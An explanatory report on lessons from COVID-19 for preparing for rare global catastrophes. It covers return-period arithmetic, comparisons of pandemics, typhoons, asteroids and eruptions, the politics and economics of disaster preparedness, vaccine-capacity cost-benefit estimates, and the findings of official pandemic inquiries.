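# Lessons from COVID-19 for Preparing for Rare Global Catastrophes

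## COVID-19 among rare global disasters

COVID-19, a respiratory disease caused by a new coronavirus, appeared in China in late 2019, reached almost every country within months and led to millions of deaths over the next four years. Experts had long warned of such a pandemic, but most governments had planned for it badly. Researchers and officials have since asked what it can teach about preparing for other rare and severe events, such as worse pandemics, the strongest typhoons and asteroid impacts. *Lessons from COVID-19 for GCR governance* (Rietveld, Hobson and colleagues, 2024) explains that global catastrophes are so rare that anyone who studies them has to learn from smaller ones, and that COVID-19 is now among the most informative cases.

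### Terms

A *global catastrophic risk* is the risk of an event that seriously harms human well-being across the world. Scholars disagree about how much harm qualifies, and COVID-19 is a borderline case.

A *low-probability, high-consequence event* is one that is unlikely in any given year but would cause extreme damage, whether or not the damage is global. *Origins, Worlds, and Life* (2023), the National Academies' ten-year strategy for American planetary science, applies the phrase to asteroids. *When It Strikes, Are We Ready?* (Ravan, De Groeve and colleagues, 2022) puts asteroids and COVID-19 in the same category. Averages describe such events badly. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) points out that asteroids that would do only local damage far outnumber those that could harm the whole planet. A single average figure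 for asteroid risk therefore hides the rare case that matters most.

*Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2022) splits risk into the three parts that risk analysts usually use. The *hazard* is the damaging event, *exposure* is the people and assets in its way, and *vulnerability* is how easily they are harmed. In 1908, an asteroid 40 to 80 metres across broke up over Tunguska in Siberia and flattened trees across 2,000 square kilometres, but caused little loss of life because hardly anyone lived there. In 2013, a 20-metre asteroid exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than 1,600 people. The smaller asteroid hurt more people because more were exposed to it. Vulnerability also changes over time. A solar storm like the one that disrupted telegraphs in 1859 would have done almost no harm to a society without electricity, but today it could damage power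 grids and satellites. Baum notes that modern medicine limits the harm from pandemics, while global travel and dense cities help pathogens spread.

A *super-typhoon* is a typhoon in the top wind class, whose threshold varies by agency. The US military's Joint Typhoon Warning Center sets it at 130 knots (about 240 km/h), averaged over one minute. The Philippine weather agency, PAGASA, uses 185 km/h, averaged over ten minutes. Ten-minute averages are lower than one-minute averages of the same wind, but the Philippine threshold is still easier to reach after allowing for this, so PAGASA can class a storm as a super-typhoon when the US center does not.

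### How small annual odds add up

Planners often express frequency as a *return period*, the average time between events of at least a given size. A 100-year flood has a 1% chance of happening in any one year, even the year after another such flood.

Over a lifetime the small chances accumulate. If p is the chance of the event in one year, then 1 − p is the chance of escaping it that year, and (1 − p)^100 is the chance of escaping it a hundred years running. The chance of at least one event in a century is therefore

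1 − (1 − p)^100.

If the annual probability p is 1%, the chance of a century without an event is 0.99^100, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of at least one. If p is 2%, the chance of at least one rises to 87%. The head of a Canadian disaster-research institute calculates in The Conversation that a 1% annual chance becomes 26% over a 30-year mortgage and almost 40% over 50 years.

The formula needs a value for p. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) looked for one for pandemics, using records of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. They left out later epidemics because vaccines and effective treatments changed how those ended. They measured each epidemic's intensity as deaths per year divided by world population. The intensities followed a power law, a curve whose tail thins out slowly. At the upper end, an epidemic ten times as intense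 as another is only about five times as rare, whereas under a bell curve it would be almost impossible.

They then combined this curve with the number of epidemics that broke out between 2000 and 2019, and estimated that a pandemic as intense as COVID-19 has a return period of 59 years. That estimate uses deaths reported while lockdowns and quarantines were slowing the virus. Modelling suggested that unchecked spread could have killed up to eight times as many people in some countries. A pandemic of that intensity has an estimated return period of 209 years, or a 38% chance of occurring in a century.

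Popular accounts have confused the two results. *Large pandemics are statistically more likely than we thought*, Duke-NUS medical school's summary of the study, pairs a 2% annual chance of a COVID-like pandemic with the 38% figure, which applies to the uncontained case. An annual chance of 1 in 59, or roughly 2%, gives an 82% chance over a century.

The formula also assumes that p stays the same from year to year, but the number of epidemics per year varied ninefold between 1600 and 1945. If new diseases began to emerge three times as often as now, which Marani and colleagues consider consistent with recent trends, the 38% probability would rise to 76%.

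Another argument suggests that all natural hazards pose a negligible risk, because humans have survived some 200,000 years of asteroids, eruptions and disease. One formula for events that have never happened puts the annual chance at 1/(3n) after n years without one, which gives a risk of natural extinction of about 2 in a million a year. Baum accepts the arithmetic but disputes its relevance, because civilization is only about 10,000 years old and its globally connected form is far younger. Earlier humans could have survived events that would wreck modern supply chains, and done so without leaving any trace for archaeologists. The long record is therefore weak evidence about the chance of a collapse that stops short of extinction. That seems right, though Baum does not estimate the probability of collapse, and nobody else has a good estimate.

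### The hazards compared

Estimates of how often asteroids hit the Earth come from astronomy and simulation, because there are too few recorded impacts to work from. Nugent and colleagues simulated five million asteroids with realistic orbits for 150 years, and three hit the Earth. Scaled to the roughly 22,800 real objects of 140 metres or more, that implies about 9 impacts per 100,000 years. One hit fewer or one more would have changed the estimate to 6 or 12, and other recent studies find about 4. An earlier National Academies report put the uncertainty on all such intervals at around a factor of two. For objects over a kilometre, BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *These are NASA's top 5 biggest asteroid threats* gives one impact every 500,000 years.

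Warning time for an asteroid depends on whether a telescope has already found it. The US National Science and Technology Council's *National Preparedness Strategy for Near-Earth Object Hazards and Planetary Defense* (2023) estimated that surveys had found 95% of asteroids over a kilometre, 42% of those over 140 metres, and under 1% of small ones. For pandemics and eruptions, most entries on area, warning and duration in the table below come from Blong's *Four Global Catastrophic Risks* (2021). The eruption in the table is similar to Tambora's in 1815, which scores 7 out of 8 on the Volcanic Explosivity Index.

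| Event | Estimated frequency | Area affected | Warning time | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic of COVID-19's intensity | Marani and colleagues: every 59 years, or every 209 if uncontained | Almost all land | Blong: a few weeks | Blong: several years |
| Pandemic of 1918's intensity | Marani and colleagues: every 400 years; Blong: every 100 to 200 | Almost all land | Blong: a few weeks | Blong: 3 to 5 years or longer |
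| Super-typhoon | Most years somewhere in the western North Pacific; much rarer on any one coast | Parts of one or a few countries | Days | Hours to a day or so in any one place |
| Asteroid of about 20 m | National Academies: every 50 to 100 years | A city and its surroundings | None at Chelyabinsk | A single blast |
| Asteroid of about 140 m | National Academies: every 20,000 years; Nugent and colleagues: every 11,000 | A region the size of several US states or a small country | Potentially years or decades for a known object; perhaps none for an unknown one | A single blast, then fires or flooding |
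| Asteroid over 1 km | BBC Sky at Night Magazine: every 500,000 years | The whole world | Probably long, since surveys have found most of them | A single impact, then cooling of uncertain length |
| Very large eruption | Blong: about twice in 1,000 years | Blong: up to 3 to 5 million km² directly; cooling over half the Earth or more | Blong: a year or two of unrest, but only weeks of clear signs | Blong: under a week, then 3 to 5 years of cooling |

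Eruptions larger than Tambora's are possible. Baum cites an estimated probability of 6 in 100,000 a year for "super-eruptions", which makes them about as rare as the impact of a 140-metre asteroid.

Among the events in the table that would affect the whole world, a pandemic like COVID-19 is by far the most frequent. The two estimates for a repeat of the 1918 pandemic differ by a factor of two to four, so both are rough. A very large volcanic eruption is the most similar to a pandemic, with weeks of usable warning followed by several years of disruption across much of the planet. A typhoon requires a different response, because governments have days to evacuate people and then rebuild after the storm has passed.

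A single super-typhoon is regional because it takes its energy from warm sea water and weakens over land or cooler ocean, whereas a virus copies itself in each new host and travels wherever the host goes. A typhoon may strike several countries, but the rest of the world remains intact and can send help, which was hardly true in 2020. The economic effects could spread further if the storm closed an important hub. Baum reports the same concern about volcanoes near Taiwan, a major maker of semiconductors, and near the Strait of Malacca, a major shipping lane. The comparison is loose because a storm passes much sooner than the effects of an eruption do.

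### What COVID-19 cost

Official reports attribute 7.0 million deaths to COVID-19 from 2020 to 2023. This count omits people who died of COVID-19 without being tested, and people who died of something else because the health system could not treat them. Both groups are included in *excess deaths*, the number of deaths from all causes above what would be expected without the disaster. WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) estimates 22.1 million excess deaths from 2020 to 2023, about three times the reported number. The worst year was 2021, with 10.4 million excess deaths, which put total deaths worldwide 17.9% above the expected level.

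Published estimates of excess deaths range from about 15 million to about 28 million, but they cover different periods. Gavi's *Global health progress has stagnated, putting countless lives at risk, WHO warns* reports WHO's earlier estimate of 14.9 million, which covers only 2020 and 2021. WHO's newer estimate of 22.1 million covers twice as many years. Down To Earth's *COVID-19* (2026) says the newer estimate also uses an improved method, but the method probably accounts for little of the gap, because the percentages in the new report imply about 14 million excess deaths in the first two years, close to the old figure. The higher totals come from other models and run past 2021. All of these estimates are uncertain because they depend on modelling how many people would have died without the pandemic, and because many countries register deaths poorly. Of some 61 million deaths worldwide in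 2023, only about a third were reported to WHO with a cause.

The larger toll also implies a return period longer than 59 years. Marani and colleagues based that figure on about 2.5 million deaths a year, but 22.1 million deaths over four years is about 5.5 million a year. A pandemic of that intensity would have a return period somewhere between their estimates of 59 and 209 years.

Blong wrote in 2021 that the accumulated cost of COVID-19 to the world's economies easily exceeded several trillion dollars, compared with annual world output of a little under $90 trillion at the time.

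### Was it a global catastrophe?

Whether COVID-19 counts as a global catastrophe depends on the threshold used. In 2008, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposed a rough scale. A disaster that causes 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses is a global catastrophe, one that causes 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage is not, and the boundary between them is left vague. Blong follows this scale and counts COVID-19, though he thought the final toll might stay below 10 million. The WHO's present estimate is at least double that figure. He lists four other global catastrophes since 1900: the two world wars, the 1918 influenza and the depression of the 1930s. That makes five in about 120 years, or roughly one every 25 years. At that rate, the chance of another within a decade is about one in three.

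Other scholars use a much higher threshold, and some reserve the term for events that kill a billion people. Baum requires a significant loss to civilization's long-term prospects, through extinction, a lasting collapse or a long delay in its development, and observes that COVID-19 threatened neither extinction nor collapse. The definition in US law, which AEI's *Global existential risks* reproduces, is similar. It covers events able to "significantly harm or set back human civilization" on a global scale, but does not specify what counts as a setback. Rietveld and colleagues conclude that COVID-19 is either too small to qualify or just large enough, in a field that mostly studies scenarios with hundreds of millions or billions of deaths.

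The dispute is about how to define a global catastrophe, not about what happened. If the term means serious harm to well-being across the world, COVID-19 clearly qualifies, though as a small one. The stricter definitions are a useful reminder that COVID-19 did not fully test how countries would cope with something worse. It killed roughly 0.3% of the world's population, but governments, power grids and food supplies kept working nearly everywhere. A catastrophe that broke those systems would also break much of what countries used to respond to COVID-19.

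### The black-swan dispute

Many people have called the pandemic a "black swan". The phrase comes from a 2007 book by Nassim Taleb, a statistician and former options trader. He defined a black swan as an event whose possibility nothing in the past convincingly points to, that has an extreme impact, and that people explain afterwards as if it had been predictable.

COVID-19 meets the second condition but fails the first, because there had been many pandemics before it and governments had run exercises on them. The article in The Conversation questions whether the third is a usable test, because if people always find explanations in hindsight, a justified "we could have seen this coming" looks the same as an unjustified one. Blong prefers to call pandemics and large eruptions "unknown knowns", things people understand in principle without having thought through the consequences. Taleb has said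 that COVID-19 was not a black swan.

The label is partly justified, because nobody could have predicted the virus, the city or the month, and Blong allows only a few weeks between an incipient epidemic and a pandemic. But earthquakes are also unpredictable in their details, and engineers still treat them as foreseeable when they write building codes. The label matters in practice because officials who failed to prepare can use the event's supposed rarity as an excuse, and their successors can use it as a reason not to prepare for the next one.

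## Why societies underprepare, and what preparing is worth

Most governments knew that another pandemic would come sooner or later, but few acted on it. Noy and Uher (2022), in *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?*, survey four risks that they think economists neglect: solar storms, super-volcanoes, severe pandemics and misaligned artificial intelligence. They recall a letter in which members of the British Academy told Queen Elizabeth that nobody had foreseen the 2008 financial crisis because of "a failure of the collective imagination of many bright people". That phrase describes the problem but doesn't explain it, and researchers have since proposed more specific causes.

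### Why people and governments neglect rare disasters

People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the *availability heuristic* in 1973. In one experiment, they asked whether K is more often the first or the third letter of an English word. Most people said the first, because words that start with K are easier to think of, but K is more often the third. Before 2020, hardly anyone alive could remember a pandemic as bad as that of 1918, so this habit would have led people to underestimate the danger.

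A recent disaster has the opposite effect, but the effect wears off. The economist Justin Gallagher found in 2014 that American households buy more flood insurance in the year after a local flood, and that the number of policies then falls steadily back to its old level. Communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with the flooded ones also bought more, at about a third of the rate. Vaccine manufacturing followed a similar pattern after COVID-19. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, note that the world at its peak made 580 million doses a month of mRNA vaccine, the type sold by Pfizer and Moderna. By 2022 companies were reportedly closing some of that capacity. Factories without orders lose money, so companies could have had reason to close them even if they had not forgotten the pandemic.

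The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener calls the neglect of very rare catastrophes the "tragedy of the uncommons". His 2016 article gives three causes. The first is availability again, because nobody has lived through the event. The second is numbing, which means that concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims. A million deaths may move people less than one child whose name they know. The third is that officials have less fear of being punished for negligence, because a bad enough catastrophe would destroy the courts and electorates that might punish them. This last cause cannot explain the failures before COVID-19, since courts and elections kept working, but it could matter for a much worse catastrophe.

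Preparing for catastrophes also faces a problem like the tragedy of the commons, because each country is tempted to let others pay. An asteroid survey or a new vaccine technology helps every country, including those that did not pay for it. Economists call this a *global public good*, and a country that benefits without paying a *free rider*. Glennerster and colleagues describe the same temptation with vaccine factories. A country that builds its own in advance competes less for scarce supplies once a pandemic starts, so its neighbours benefit without paying.

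Their figures also show that free riding explains little of the failure to prepare. They estimate that the United States would gain a net $61 billion, or $183 a person, by building enough vaccine capacity for its own population while every other country did nothing. Brazil would gain a net $15 billion. Free riding may explain why small countries wait for large ones, but the United States had good reason to act alone and did not. Private companies had less reason to build capacity, because COVID-19 vaccines sold for $6 to $40, while the capacity to make one course a year was worth about $5,800 to society in early 2021.

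Successful preparation can also undermine its own support, a problem known as the *preparedness paradox*. If a city boards up its windows and evacuates before a hurricane, few people die, and the survivors may decide that the warning was exaggerated. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, argue that nobody should judge a forecast by its accuracy if people changed their behaviour because of it. Their example is from June 2020, when Anthony Fauci, then the US government's best-known expert on infectious disease, warned that the country could reach 100,000 new infections a day. They read this as a statement of what would happen if people did not act. The country did pass that number in early November.

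The logic of the paradox is sound, but to measure how much harm it does, we would need to know what would have happened without the preparation. Bad forecasters can also use the paradox as an excuse, by claiming that the disaster they predicted didn't happen because people heeded their warning.

### What voters reward

Politicians might neglect prevention because it wins no votes. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this using the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For nearly all of the country's 3,141 counties, they compared the vote for the party in the White House with federal disaster spending over the previous three years. That spending included both relief after a disaster, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood defences, training for firefighters and planning for hurricanes.

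The method compares each county with itself at other elections and removes nationwide effects in each year, so a county's usual party loyalties or a national recession should not distort the result. It also adjusts for the amount of disaster damage and the party's previous share of the vote.

Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 a person was associated with a gain of about 0.8 percentage points in the incumbent party's vote share, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, even when a project began and ended within one presidential term. Federal spending largely matched these incentives, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness between 1985 and 2004.

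Healy and Malhotra found, however, that relief payments to individuals won votes but spending on whole communities, such as clearing debris, did not. Voters may therefore favor private money over public goods more than they favor cure over prevention. Most preparedness is a public good, so either preference would work against it.

Healy and Malhotra then estimated the value of preparedness by relating the damage in each county to preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles. A 1% increase in spending went with a 0.105% fall in damage. Nationally, 1% of the spending was $6.7 million and 0.105% of the damage was $49.4 million, so each dollar saved about $7.37 within one four-year cycle. Flood defences keep working after that. Assuming that they lose 6% of their value a year and that the money could have earned 4% annual interest elsewhere, Healy and Malhotra put the total saving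 at about $15 per dollar.

That figure is imprecise, since the standard error on the 0.105% estimate implies a 95% range of roughly $1.60 to $13 for the first cycle and $3 to $27 in total. It is also an average over the projects that governments chose to fund. If they funded the best ones first, the next dollar would save less, as Healy and Malhotra acknowledge. Because the data cover American floods, storms and similar hazards, the estimate is weak evidence of what preparing for pandemics or asteroids is worth.

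Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters do not want prevention. Healy and Malhotra observed votes rather than opinions, and people cannot reward spending they have never heard about. Gilens and colleagues surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to put prevention before relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Majorities favoured prevention even among Trump voters and people with little trust in government.

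These preferences also persisted when people read counterarguments. On a scale from 0 to 1, support for putting prevention first averaged 0.80 among people who read only the arguments for it, and 0.72 among those who also read the arguments for relief. Support for putting relief first fell by a similar amount, from 0.61 to 0.55. Enthusiasm for prevention remained high in 2023, when COVID-19 was no longer prominent in the news, which is evidence against the theory that the public forgets.

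Respondents also preferred hypothetical governors who had spent more on prevention. This is weaker evidence because the survey told respondents what the governor had spent, which real voters seldom know. Ballot measures are a better test because the votes are real. Gilens and colleagues found that measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other measures.

Both studies can be right if voters want prevention but rarely notice it. In that case, politicians who publicised their preparations could expect more reward than the election results suggest. Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than about prevention.

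### Expected annual loss

The harm from neglecting preparation depends on how much damage disasters do on average. The usual measure is the *expected annual loss*, the chance of an event in a given year multiplied by the loss if it happens. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) gives rough figures for a "mega-virus" and for severe storms, with losses expressed as a share of society's consumption and deaths converted into an equivalent loss of consumption. In the paper's model, the average loss per event is 1/(β + 1), which is about 17% of consumption for the virus (β = 5) and 1% for storms (β = 100).

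They do not consider asteroids. The table below uses a frequency of one impact per 500,000 years for asteroids over a kilometre across, and assumes the worst case, that an impact would destroy everything.

| Hazard | Chance in one year | Average loss, as a share of consumption | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 2% | 16.7% | 0.33% |
| Severe storm | 14% | 1.0% | 0.14% |
| Asteroid over 1 km | 0.0002% | 100% (assumed) | 0.0002% |

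By these numbers, the virus costs more than twice as much as storms and over 1,600 times as much as the asteroid. The true figure for the asteroid is probably even lower, because if none of the large objects that surveys have already found is on course to hit, only the few undiscovered ones contribute to the risk.

The ranking of the virus relative to the storm is much less certain. Martin and Pindyck call their figures speculative, and a 2% chance is high for a pandemic this severe. Marani and colleagues estimate that a repeat of the 1918 pandemic would occur once in 400 years. At that rate, the virus's expected loss falls to 0.04%, well below the storm's.

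Estimates for solar storms vary even more. Noy and Uher cite a study that puts the global loss at up to $3.4 trillion in the first year if a storm cut off power for the whole year. Other studies expect only short outages and modest costs. Researchers usually describe a storm like the one in 1859 as a 100-year event, which means a chance of about 10% per decade, but one team puts the chance at 0.46% to 1.88% per decade, roughly 5 to 20 times lower.

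Expected loss also treats one huge loss as equal to many small ones with the same total. A society can usually recover from losing 1% of its consumption, but it might never recover from losing half.

### Why averages from short records mislead

Expected losses are especially hard to estimate when losses are *fat-tailed*, meaning that a few extreme events account for most of the total. Suppose that ordinary epidemics kill 10,000 people every year, and that each year there is a 1% chance of a pandemic that kills 20 million. The true average is 210,000 deaths a year. A planner with 20 years of records has an 82% chance of seeing no pandemic, and in that case would calculate an average of 10,000, about a twentieth of the true figure. A planner whose records include a pandemic would calculate at least 1 million, almost five times the true figure.

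Real pandemics are harder still, because their sizes vary widely. Under a power law, the chance that an event exceeds a large size x is roughly proportional to x^−α, where α is the tail exponent. A smaller α means a fatter tail. If α is 1, an event ten times as large is ten times as rare, so large and small events contribute equally to the average. If α is below 1, each step up in size contributes more than the one before, so the total grows without limit and the mean is infinite. The average of recorded events then never settles on a stable value, however long the record.

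Taleb and colleagues report that Cirillo and Taleb used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest events, and estimated that α was below 1 for pandemic deaths. Marani and colleagues fitted a power law with an α of about 0.7. At that value, each tenfold step up in intensity adds about twice as much to expected deaths as the step below it. Both analyses depend on old and uncertain death tolls, but they agree that α is below 1.

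Deaths cannot be infinite, because they cannot exceed the world's population. But the average then depends heavily on where the curve stops, which cannot be determined from the records. When Glennerster and colleagues estimated future losses from pandemics, they capped intensity at 17.8 deaths per thousand people per year, a high estimate for the 1918 flu, and arrived at an expected loss of $712 billion a year. Halving the cap reduced this to $494 billion, and doubling it gave $836 billion. With no cap short of human extinction, the figure was almost $1.5 trillion, more than half of which came from allowing for pandemics worse than 1918.

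A sample average can be useless even when the true mean is finite. Taleb and colleagues consider the "80/20" pattern, in which a fifth of the cases account for four-fifths of the total (α is about 1.13). They calculate that it would take 100 trillion observations to estimate its mean as reliably as 30 observations estimate the mean of a bell curve.

Taleb and colleagues conclude that planners should prepare for extremes. The Netherlands, for instance, designs its dykes for the highest seas its engineers can model and pays little attention to the average sea level. They also argue that officials should not wait for better data when a danger can multiply and spread to everyone. They were answering the epidemiologist John Ioannidis, who had warned early in the pandemic against making decisions without reliable data.

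Their advice is most convincing when acting early is cheap. It is less useful for deciding how much to spend or which hazard to spend it on, because advocates of preparing for eruptions or solar storms can also point to a terrible worst case. Noy and Uher cite the economist Martin Weitzman on this difficulty. For the most extreme disasters, the expected loss depends on whether probabilities shrink faster than damage grows, and there is too little experience to tell. The same uncertainty makes such losses hard to insure.

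### Choosing among several catastrophes

Governments face many hazards at once. Martin and Pindyck show that when the hazards are large, taking every measure whose benefits exceed its costs can be a mistake.

They describe each hazard with two numbers. The benefit, w, is the largest share of consumption that society would give up for ever to be rid of it. The cost, τ, is the share that society would actually have to give up. A third number, η, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists usually put it between 2 and 5. Martin and Pindyck convert benefits and costs into units of welfare:

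B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1

K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1

Their rule is to choose the set of hazards that gives the highest value of

V = (1 + the sum of the Bs) ÷ (the product of all the (1 + K)s).

Doing nothing gives V = 1. The benefits of several projects add together, but their costs multiply.

With η at 4, eliminating the mega-virus on their list would be worth 30.9% of consumption and cost 2%, so B is 2.030 and K is 0.062. Eliminating the harm from earthquakes, also on the list, would be worth 2% and cost 1%, so B is 0.063 and K is 0.031. Each project passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, and the earthquake project's benefit is twice its cost.

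| Policy | Calculation | V |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1.00 |
| Earthquakes only | 1.063 ÷ 1.031 | 1.03 |
| Virus only | 3.030 ÷ 1.062 | 2.85 |
| Both | 3.093 ÷ (1.062 × 1.031) | 2.82 |

The best choice is to eliminate the virus and live with the earthquakes. Without the virus, people can expect a richer future, and richer people lose less welfare from the same proportional damage. Protection from earthquakes is then worth only about 0.7% of the remaining consumption, which is less than the 1% it costs. In general, when society is going to eliminate one hazard, a second project is worthwhile only if its ratio of B to K exceeds 1 plus the B of the first. The ratio for earthquakes is about 2, below the required 3.03.

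Picking the best project first and then working down the list can fail too. Martin and Pindyck give an example with three hazards. Dealing with the first has a benefit (B) of 1 and a cost (K) of 0.5, while each of the other two has B = 0.6 and K = 0.25. If society could deal with only one, it should choose the first, for a V of 1.33. Dealing with all three gives 1.37, but the best policy is to deal with only the second and third, which gives 1.41.

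Which catastrophes are worth averting also depends on η. If η is 2, it is worth averting all seven on the list except earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. If η is 4, it is worth averting the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. Better data would not settle the choice, because η is partly a judgement about how to weigh rich and poor generations.

This result is a weak reason to neglect preparation today, because the hurdle rises only once society has removed a large part of some other risk, and the world is far from doing that for any of the seven risks. Measures with very high returns, such as storm warnings appear to have, could clear a higher hurdle anyway.

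In the model, a measure is also more worthwhile if it works against more than one hazard. If a single policy would prevent both nuclear terrorism and bioterrorism, Martin and Pindyck treat the two as one catastrophe, so society gets both benefits and pays once. The same reasoning supports all-hazards readiness, provided the shared capacity reduces the harm from each hazard.

### The value of vaccine factories built in advance

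The most detailed estimate of what preparing for a pandemic is worth concerns vaccine production. During COVID-19, it took about two years after the virus was detected to produce enough vaccine for 70% of the world. Glennerster and colleagues point out that most of this time was spent expanding production rather than discovering or approving the vaccines. They propose building enough capacity in advance to reach 70% of the world within six months.

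The programme would cost $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year after that. It would add enough capacity to make 24 billion vaccine courses a year, about three for every person in the world. The plan includes this excess because some vaccines will fail and a factory built for one type cannot quickly switch to another. Between pandemics, manufacturers could use the reserved capacity for routine vaccines.

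Glennerster and colleagues compare this with waiting for the pandemic and then spending heavily, even building factories before regulators have approved a vaccine. In that case, shortages of equipment and materials mean that governments can quickly add capacity for at most 4.5 billion courses a year.

To value the difference, they first estimate how often pandemics will occur. Using a 2023 correction to the work of Marani and colleagues, they estimate one pandemic at least as intense as COVID-19 every 105 years, compared with every 59 years in the original study. With WHO's newer, higher estimate of excess deaths, their formula gives about one every 180 years.

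Glennerster, Che and colleagues, in *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics*, cite a more pessimistic model by Madhav and colleagues, which forecasts three pandemics at least as severe as COVID-19 every century.

To put a price on the harm, Glennerster, Snyder and Tan value each death at $1.3 million, a global average derived from what people will pay to reduce small risks to their lives. They estimate lost output from five past epidemics and assume that losses from closed schools rise in proportion. The output estimate is shaky because it relies on only five cases, and for SARS and Zika they simply set the number of deaths at 1,000. This weakness matters less because deaths make up 73% of the $712 billion expected annual loss and lost output only 16%.

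That total depends heavily on the discount rate, r, which sets how much less a future loss counts than a present one. They assume that r is 4% and that income per person grows by y = 1.6% a year, which makes future losses larger. The annual figure is this year's expected loss multiplied by r ÷ (r − y), or 1.67. If r is 2%, the multiplier becomes 5 and the annual loss rises from $712 billion to $2.1 trillion, even though the pandemic risk is unchanged. With r at 4%, halving the chance of a pandemic cuts the loss to $356 billion, the lowest figure in any of their scenarios.

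In the baseline case, the programme's benefits exceed its costs by $735 billion in present value. That is over $500 billion more than the net benefit of waiting for a pandemic and then building. The calculation allows for vaccines that fail and people who refuse them.

A rough check suggests that the conclusion is more reliable than the exact figure. At a 4% discount rate, spending $60 billion now and $5 billion a year for ever costs about $185 billion in today's money. A net gain of $500 billion therefore implies extra benefits of about $685 billion. These could shrink by nearly three-quarters before the programme lost money, so it would still be worthwhile if the odds of a pandemic were halved.

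The larger doubts about reserve vaccine capacity are practical. The next virus may be much harder to vaccinate against than the coronavirus was, in which case most of the capacity would sit idle. Reserve factories can also fail when governments need them. The American company Emergent BioSolutions had a contract to keep capacity ready, but contamination at its plant prevented it from supplying Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine as planned. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan suggest encouraging reserve factories to make other vaccines in normal times, so that any faults are found before the next pandemic.

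## What the official inquiries found

Official inquiries offer detail on what went wrong inside particular governments in 2020, because their members read internal documents and questioned the people in charge. The first large inquiry was an international review that the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) requested in May 2020. A year later, the thirteen-member Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response published its findings in *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* (2021). Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, led the panel. Britain's inquiry, under the former judge Heather Hallett, has been slower and more thorough, and its first report deals entirely with preparedness.

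### How an inquiry reaches its findings

As a statutory inquiry, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry can compel people to hand over documents and testify under oath. It held public hearings from June 2023 to March 2026, and bereaved families took part formally. Its *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) drew on more than 200 witness statements, 68 witnesses and 18,000 documents. Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Australia chose commissions of experts instead. Hallett concedes that these may be quicker and cheaper, though most cannot compel evidence. The Panel finished in about eight months, using published studies, interviews, WHO's internal correspondence and submissions from governments.

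Documents and testimony can establish what people knew and decided. To call a decision a mistake, an inquiry must also judge what would have happened otherwise, which is *counterfactual reasoning*. Rietveld and colleagues, at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, propose a method for this. They look for "inflection points", decisions or omissions that changed the course of the pandemic, in four clusters: preparedness, early action, vaccines, and non-pharmaceutical interventions such as distancing and lockdowns. In each cluster they ask four things:

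- What information did people have at the time?
- How did they reach the decision?
- Did they have the capacity to do something else?
- How did they communicate the decision to the public?

The first and third questions protect officials from unfair blame, because officials cannot act on a fact that nobody knows or use a contact-tracing system that does not exist. But the system may be missing because of an earlier decision, so the method often places the fault several years earlier.

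Rietveld and colleagues suggest using forecasting models and structured questioning of experts to estimate what a different choice would have achieved. Neither method can give a definite answer because, in a phrase they quote, "we cannot rerun history". Any figure for the deaths that an earlier decision would have prevented comes from a model.

Hindsight is a well-known weakness of inquiries, and the Panel admits that its judgements benefit from it. A less obvious weakness is selection bias. Inquiries follow disasters that happened, so their members read the warnings that came true and few of those that did not. The Panel also compared 28 countries, which it chose partly because they had the best, worst or middling death rates. Reviewers who already know which countries did well will find it easy to see good leadership in them.

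Witnesses also have reputations to protect. Matt Hancock, Britain's health secretary from July 2018 to June 2021, told Hallett's inquiry that the national pandemic strategy was "woefully inadequate", but he had been responsible for it for about 18 months before the virus arrived.

### The warnings before 2020

In 2003, SARS, a coronavirus disease, spread to 29 countries and territories and killed 774 of the 8,096 people known to have caught it. Health workers could contain it because patients did not pass on the virus until several days after their symptoms began. According to the Panel, experts understood even then that a similar virus would be much more dangerous if people without symptoms could spread it.

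Between the 2009 influenza pandemic and COVID-19, at least 11 high-level panels and commissions published 16 reports on how to prepare for pandemics. Governments never carried out most of the recommendations. A 2016 commission, for example, called for an extra $4.5 billion a year for preparedness. Over a century that would come to $450 billion, less than a tenth of the more than $6 trillion the commission estimated pandemics could cost in that time.

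Other proposals were weakened before they were adopted. After the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016, a UN panel under Tanzania's president, Jakaya Kikwete, asked the General Assembly to create a high-level council on health crises. The secretary-general appointed a task force to follow up, which in 2017 proposed only an independent mechanism to report on the world's preparedness. This became the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, whose members are appointed by the heads of WHO and the World Bank. In September 2019, about three months before the first known COVID-19 patients fell ill in Wuhan, the Board warned in its first annual report that a fast-moving respiratory pathogen could kill 50 to 80 million people and that the world was not ready. The Board had no power to make governments respond.

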